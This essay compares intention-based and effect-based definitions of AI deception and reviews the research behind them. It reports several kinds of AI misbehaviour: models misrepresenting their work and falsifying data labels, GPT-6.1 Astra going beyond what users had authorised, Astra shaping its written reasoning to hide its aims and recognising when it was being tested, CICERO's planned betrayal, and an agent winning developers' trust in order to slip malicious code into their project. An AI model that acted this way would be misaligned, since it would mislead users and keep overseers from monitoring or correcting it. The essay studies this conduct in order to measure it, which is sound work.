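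*Shielding* starts from a policy that the engineers know to be honest. Whenever training produces a better one, a program uses the definition of deception to check it against the current policy in every possible situation, and accepts it only if it passes. The signaller can therefore still learn to influence the target by telling the truth. But if the engineers started by mistake from the policy that always defends, the check would compare the bluff with itself, find no intention to influence the target, and approve it.

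Both methods also share the definition's limits. Suppose a weak signaller preferred defending for its own sake. It would always defend after either kind of training, and the target would misjudge one signaller in ten, as before. Neither method would prevent this, because the signaller wouldn't be defending in order to influence anyone. Definitions without an intention condition would treat this case differently.

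Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. The best policies in both games are easy to find on paper, each game lasts a single step, and checking every situation might be impossible in a realistic environment. They don't know whether shielding would generally find good honest policies. The experiment does show that a computer can apply the definition, which was not easy with any of the logical formulas.

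### Looking for intentions in CoinRun and GPT-4

A program can calculate what a signaller intends in a toy game because the payoffs are known. For other systems, Ward and colleagues propose a *behavioural* version of their definition, which replaces the comparison of utilities with an experiment. A system counts as intending an outcome if it changes its policy when the experimenter guarantees that outcome, subject to the same requirement that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. They prove that this matches the original definition for an agent that responds optimally to every change and switches policies only when it strictly gains by doing so. The test may be misleading for other systems, since anything that changes its behaviour under some intervention will appear to have intentions.

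Ward and colleagues first applied this to published results on CoinRun, the game in which an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. When researchers put the coin directly in front of that agent, it still ran to the end. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change its policy, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in various places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues admit they couldn't check every combination of outcomes. As with Alice's gift, an agent with several reasons might not react when the experimenter guarantees only one, so they conclude only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason on its own for the first agent to run to the end.

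They then tried the method on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, by adding a sentence to a prompt and checking whether the meaning of the answer changed. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

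In another demonstration, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", the model first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on, as the definition requires when an outcome is only a means.

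These are single exchanges, so they don't show how often the model behaved this way, and one of them went wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped translating once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may not have recognised what the French text described until the user named C-4 in English, in which case it was like Louis and the pedestrian. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 may have led it to give harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness.

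A further prompt could have narrowed this down. If the user had named C-4 without claiming to know how to make it, and the model had still refused, the name, rather than the guaranteed outcome, would have caused the refusal. Any such test has this problem, because every sentence that guarantees an outcome for a language model also gives it other information.

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 only for intention. To show deception, they would also have had to establish that the user believed a false claim that the model did not believe. A language model will readily write that it believes a claim, but under the behavioural definition it does so only if it acts as though the claim were true and would act differently if the claim were false.

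## Deception defined by its effects, and how language models are tested for it

Under an effect-based definition, a system deceives if it produces false beliefs in its users in a regular or useful way, so researchers can apply the definition without establishing what the system believes or intends. Several groups that study language models have chosen such definitions, mainly because they doubted that anyone would soon settle the question of intention.

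### False beliefs in the pursuit of something else

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, surveyed AI systems that had learned to mislead people. They define deception as "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. They find it hard to say whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires, so they look for regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs while the system optimises for something other than truth. They think the relevant question for reducing risk is whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human.

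The word "systematic" is meant to exclude accidents. Park and colleagues set aside confabulation, in which a chatbot makes something up, and deepfakes, which people use to run scams, because neither involves an AI system systematically manipulating anyone.

The cases that Park and colleagues do count as deception are varied. In one experiment, human reviewers watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and approved when it seemed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked the same to them. Park and colleagues call this deception, though they note that the system wasn't aware of the reviewers. They also include chatbots that agree with whatever the user thinks, and language models that repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. They admit that such cases are less clear than a deliberate strategy,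 because the system may not "know" that it is producing false beliefs.

Park and colleagues word their definition a little differently in two places, and the difference matters for the misconceptions. In the abstract, the false beliefs arise "in the pursuit of" another outcome, but in the introduction they are "a means to accomplish" it. A model that learned to predict text will repeat the claim about knuckles because people often write it. The reader's resulting false belief doesn't help the model to predict anything, so it is hardly a means. Only the abstract's wording fits this case, at least on a strict reading, but Park and colleagues still count it as deception.

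### A definition from animal signalling

Biologists had already faced a similar problem. If deception requires intention, animals without advanced cognition can't deceive, yet deception seems widespread among animals, as *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) points out. The philosopher Brian Skyrms therefore calls it deception when a sender systematically sends misinformation and benefits at the receiver's expense.

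Zachary Kenton and Tom Everitt, who later worked together on *Discovering Agents*, took the biologists' approach when they and others wrote *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). They adapted a definition by the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki. A signal is deceptive if:

- a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller, which may include the withholding of a signal;
- the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
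- X is not the case.

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a lamp is in stock, and the customer pays for it. Paying would be appropriate if the shop had the lamp, and each sale raises the chatbot's reward. If the shop has no lamp, the message was deceptive, regardless of what the chatbot thought.

Their one change is to add the clause about withholding. Searcy and Nowicki had left it out because the idea mostly applies to animals that cooperate, and biologists usually study signals in fights or mate choice. People want AI systems to cooperate with them, so a system can deceive them by keeping quiet about something important.

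The condition that the system benefits separates deception from error. The benefit can be a higher reward in training or progress towards a goal that researchers infer from how the system behaves in unfamiliar conditions. *Alignment of Language Agents* gives a practical reason for the condition. Developers may never eliminate all errors, because errors have many causes, including chance, but they might prevent deception by changing what benefits the system. The definition has no condition about the receiver's interests, so a white lie counts as deception, though it wouldn't for Skyrms. Kenton, Everitt and their colleagues wanted to know whether an AI system's statements were true even when a false one would benefit the listener.

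In the war game from the last section, a weak signaller that defends for its own sake does not deceive the target under the intention-based definition of 2023, and neither does one misled by a faulty gauge. Under the 2021 definition both do, because the target holds back, which benefits the signaller and would be the right response if the signaller were strong.

Suppose the designers follow the advice about benefits and stop rewarding the signaller when the target holds back. The signaller that likes defending will behave as before, but it no longer benefits when the target holds back. The definition therefore now classes its behaviour as an error, even though the target's beliefs haven't changed.

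### One citation for two definitions

Later work has mostly followed the effect-based approach, with variations. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) treats deception as misrepresenting the truth in a way that can change what the recipient does, usually to the deceiver's advantage. It leaves out intention on the grounds that the field doesn't yet know whether ascribing intentions to language models is useful. Yet it cites both Park and colleagues and the 2023 paper by Ward and his co-authors for this notion, and the Ward paper makes intention a condition. The definitions in these two sources therefore classify the weak signaller who simply likes defending differently.

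*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) goes furthest. It classes as deceptive any actions or outputs that "reliably mislead other parties", and its list of causes includes repeated errors in the training data and a system's inaccurate model of the world. A sincere system with bad information therefore counts as deceptive, like the signaller with the faulty gauge. This is reasonable for standards, since the user is misled whether or not the system is sincere, but it gives up the distinction between deception and error that *Alignment of Language Agents* aimed to keep.

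The choice of definition also changes what a general claim about deception means. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), concludes that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" engage in deceptive behaviour when external conditions trigger it. Under an effect-based definition, this means that such systems will end up misleading people whenever it is advantageous. If deception requires intention, the claim becomes the much stronger prediction that capable systems will inevitably plan to mislead us.

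### Five cases

The definitions can be compared on five cases:

- **Invented citation.** A legal assistant program cites a court case that doesn't exist, and a lawyer believes that it does.
- **Flattery.** Developers trained a chatbot on users' approval ratings. It tells a novelist that a weak draft is ready to publish.
- **Bluff.** A poker program with poor cards makes a large bet, and the other players fold.
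- **Misleading truth.** A sales program says that a used car passed its inspection. It did, three years ago, but the buyer assumes that the inspection was recent.
- **Known falsehood.** A coding assistant reports that it ran the tests, although its own notes record that it skipped them.

| Case | Intention-based definition (2023) | Park and colleagues | *Alignment of Language Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|
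| Invented citation | No, unless it made up the case to influence the lawyer | No, if it is only confabulation | Only if such citations earn it more reward |
| Flattery | Only if it praises the draft to influence the novelist and doesn't believe the praise | Yes | Yes, because praise earns higher ratings |
| Bluff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading truth | Yes, if it says this to sell the car and doesn't believe that the inspection was recent | Yes, if it does this regularly | Yes, if sales raise its reward |
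| Known falsehood | Only if it also says this to influence the user | Yes, if it does this regularly to some other end | Yes, if the user's acceptance raises its reward |

The three definitions agree without conditions only that a poker bluff is deception. This is the case that should worry people least, because the rules of poker allow bluffing. Park and colleagues want regulators to treat any AI system capable of deception, including special-use systems as well as language models, as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk". Read literally, the proposal would put a poker program under the same scrutiny as a system that lies to its supervisors. A regulator who used the intention-based definition would have the same problem.

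Invented citations are the hardest case to classify. Park and colleagues do not count confabulation as deception, but they do count a model's repetition of misconceptions, although in both cases the model is producing text that seems likely to come next. If a model invented citations in one answer out of three because people had rated answers with references more highly, the inventions would be systematic and would serve something other than truth, so it would be hard not to count them as deception.

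None of the definitions requires a false statement. The sales program made no false statements but can still deceive, because the definitions depend on the buyer's belief about the date (or the buyer's response to it).

The differences also affect what a developer should do about each case. Park and colleagues propose "AI lie detectors", which would compare a system's statements with its internal representation of what is true, and they expect these to help against flattery and imitation as well as strategic deception. Such a detector could catch the coding assistant, and it could catch the flattering chatbot if the chatbot represents the draft as weak. It would not flag a model that had learned the false claim about knuckles, because the model's statement would match its internal representation. The remedy therefore depends on something like a belief, which the definition was meant not to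 require.

### Evidence that a model means to mislead

The dispute over the two kinds of definition therefore depends on whether evidence can justify ascribing beliefs and intentions to language models. Park and colleagues think it probably can, though their definition doesn't rely on this. They favour functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or a desire is its role in a system, not what the system is made of. On one version of this view, we have good reason to ascribe goals to a system if we can't explain its behaviour well without them. Language models answer some questions honestly and others dishonestly, and Park and colleagues think that ascribing goals to the models helps to predict which.

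Their best example is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England trusted it, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO had planned the attack before it made the promise, so it can't have made the promise sincerely and then changed its mind.

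Another example from Park and colleagues is weaker because imitation could also explain it. After CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues attribute the reply to CICERO's goal of winning through trust, but CICERO learned to write messages from games between people, who often make such excuses. An experimenter could test the two explanations by asking the same question in a game where the other player's trust would not help CICERO win. If CICERO gave the same excuse, imitation would be the better explanation.

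Evaluators now run some experiments of this kind, changing the circumstances and comparing the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September 2026, includes tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for strategic deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo also ran 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate labels would do, and Astra falsified none. At its rate without the explanation, Astra would have falsified labels in about 34 of those runs, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference.

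This is what one would expect from a system that takes consequences into account. It doesn't show what the false labels were meant to achieve, and without some idea of that, nobody can guarantee that outcome in advance and check whether the falsification stops. In 41.1 per cent of samples at one reasoning-effort setting, and 50.6 per cent at the highest, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, with so much test awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

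The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found behaviour that looks more like a plan. It put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises that were very hard to solve by the permitted route. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the developers of an open-source project and contributed useful code to win their trust, so that they would later accept malicious code. The useful contributions make little sense except as a means to that later step. But other language models simulated the whole environment, and Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation. If it thought the developers were characters in an exercise, it wasn't trying to give a real person a false belief. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

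Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zou, Phan and others found a direction in this activity that correlated with truthfulness. When they added the direction, the model named Everest as the highest mountain even after an instruction to lie. When they subtracted it, the model denied that the highest mountain was in the Himalayas, although the user had only asked for a fact. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the activity changed the answer. It supports the claim that a model can represent a statement as false while making it, but doesn't show that the model wants anybody to believe the statement.

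*Section 4a*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes something closer to intention. The notes report that internal representations of concealment and strategic manipulation were active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. Because the notes are secondhand, this claim still needs to be checked against the assessment itself.

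### Apes, actors and parrots

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticize this kind of evidence in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), where they compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They think the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing, and they warn that research on scheming is repeating these mistakes.

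A much-quoted anecdote shows why the warning is fair. During a test of GPT-4, the model hired a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Park and colleagues emphasise that nobody suggested that it should lie, but they also report that a human evaluator gave it hints several times when it got stuck. This single episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but it is very little evidence of how often it would.

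Murray Shanahan and others raise a different objection, suggesting that language models play roles. On this account, a prompt sets up a character and the model continues as that character would, so a lie belongs to the character. Park and colleagues discuss an experiment in which the prompt told each model that it was in a house with a burglar who wanted an expensive item, and that it wanted to stop him. GPT-4 pointed him to the wrong room 98.33 per cent of the time. Since the prompt supplied the goal, the result is consistent with role-play.

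Park and colleagues reply that role-play "does little to change the basic dynamics of deception", because a system can take on a deceptive role unexpectedly and do harm in it. They respond similarly to the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which predict the next word without understanding it, since some predictions induce true beliefs in people and others induce false ones. These replies support defining deception by its effects, but they don't support the claim that a model intends to deceive.

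Explaining a model's lies as role-play also leads to different predictions than explaining them as intentional. If a model lies only because its prompt cast it as a liar, giving it another role should end the lying. If it lies to achieve some outcome, the lying should continue after a change of role but stop when that outcome is guaranteed whether or not it lies. The dispute is therefore about more than wording, and evaluators can investigate it one behaviour at a time without deciding whether models have minds.

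The evidence so far seems stronger that language models have something like beliefs than that they have intentions. Evaluators can often show that a model contains information contradicting its statement. To show intention, they must also identify the outcome the statement is meant to produce, and many have relied on the model's written reasoning for this.

A model's reasoning is becoming a worse guide to its aims. OpenAI tested how well its models follow instructions about the form or subject of their reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, Astra was told not to think about a question on American history. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then answered the question correctly. If a model can do that, an investigator can't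 infer from innocent-looking reasoning that its aims are innocent.

### What the tests count

The MASK benchmark (2025) tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. The evaluator pressures a model to say something false, for instance by making it the publicist of a festival with a poor safety record, then asks about the same fact in separate conversations without the pressure. MASK counts the model as lying if its answer under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, and as inaccurate but honest if it gives the same wrong answer throughout. This lets MASK measure honesty separately from accuracy, unlike older tests of truthfulness. MASK found that leading models would often lie under pressure, and that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

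Of the five cases, MASK would catch the known falsehood but miss the misleading truth, because the sales program's statement matches what it would say elsewhere. The role-play objection also applies, since the pressure often comes with an assigned role, but it is weaker than it may seem. An actor doesn't deceive an audience that knows the play is fiction, but a publicist's readers don't know about the role and would form a false belief.

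*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tests for something else, a lack of concern for the truth. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished the liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care about it. Its index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between how probable the model itself considers each claim and whether it asserts the claim.

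Suppose a model gives four claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it denies the first two and asserts the others, *r* is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. If it asserts the first and the last and denies the others, *r* is 0 and the index is 1. A consistent liar therefore gets the same score as an honest speaker. This is deliberate, since both keep track of the truth, but it means the index is not a test for lying.

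The researchers applied the index and a list of misleading styles to several sets of prompts, including a new set of 2,400 scenarios. They found that training on human feedback made models more indifferent to the truth, and that asking models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Their tests therefore cover the flattering chatbot and the sales program.

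OpenAI's own tests check what a model reports about its work, without assessing its beliefs or indifference. In the system card for Astra, an evaluation called "Coding Deception" measures how often a model's final message misrepresents its work, for example by falsely reporting that the model completed an action, had access to a tool, checked a result or was still working in the background. OpenAI picked tasks that tend to provoke this, so the rates are higher than in ordinary use. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. "Broken Search Tool" gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final message fails to mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra.

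These tests resemble the effect-based definitions but are looser in some ways. Silence about the broken tool counts, as a withheld signal does in *Alignment of Language Agents*, but the tests don't require evidence that the silence benefited the model or led a user to believe anything. A model that lost track of what it had done would fail just as one that hid it would.

OpenAI gives two reasons for taking such failures seriously. First, a model that misrepresents its work is harder to supervise, whatever the cause. Second, this kind of deception is a plausible sign that the model generally puts finishing the task ahead of safety. The second reason depends on why the model misreports, which the tests don't measure.

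In another part of the same system card, OpenAI does try to judge motives. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models, and a monitoring program rated the severity of any misbehaviour it found in the models' actions and written reasoning. The categories included deception and concealed uncertainty. Astra received 34 flags in the top two severity levels, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Milder flags, such as those for overstating success, appeared in 13.62 per cent of Astra's tasks and 19.46 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These figures are probably the most realistic in the card, but the problem with written reasoning applies to them too.

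### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

By these measures, Astra was more honest than the model before it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report recounted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model showed more of what OpenAI described as deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised, without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation or on how it reported its work to the user.

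OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how it defined or measured this deception. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the *Journal* that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the *Journal* didn't say which. The system card for GPT-6 Astra has had several updates since its release, but its change log doesn't mention GPT-6.1. "Coding Deception" matches the description well, since it counts false reports of completed actions, but nobody has confirmed that it was one of the two evaluations. Nor has anyone reported how often the model misreported its work on difficult tasks.

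OpenAI could shelve the model without settling the definition of deception. If a system works for hours with little supervision and then gives a false account of what it did, its user can't correct it, whether the system meant to deceive or was confused.

To repair GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI will keep the same base model, investigate the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The plan is close to what *Alignment of Language Agents* recommended in 2021, changing what benefits the system. It should work if the model learned to overstate its work because graders rewarded reports of success. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had improved at finishing tasks instead of stopping short. Training that pushed it to finish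 may therefore also have pushed it to say that it had finished.

If the model loses track of its actions during long tasks, giving it a reliable log to consult may help more than rewarding accurate reports. If it misreports to get its work accepted, training could teach it to be accurate only where graders can check. OpenAI could look for this by comparing how often the model makes false reports when it expects someone to check its work and when it expects no one to. A confused model should make them about equally often in both cases, while a model that misreports to get its work accepted should make them more often when it expects no check.
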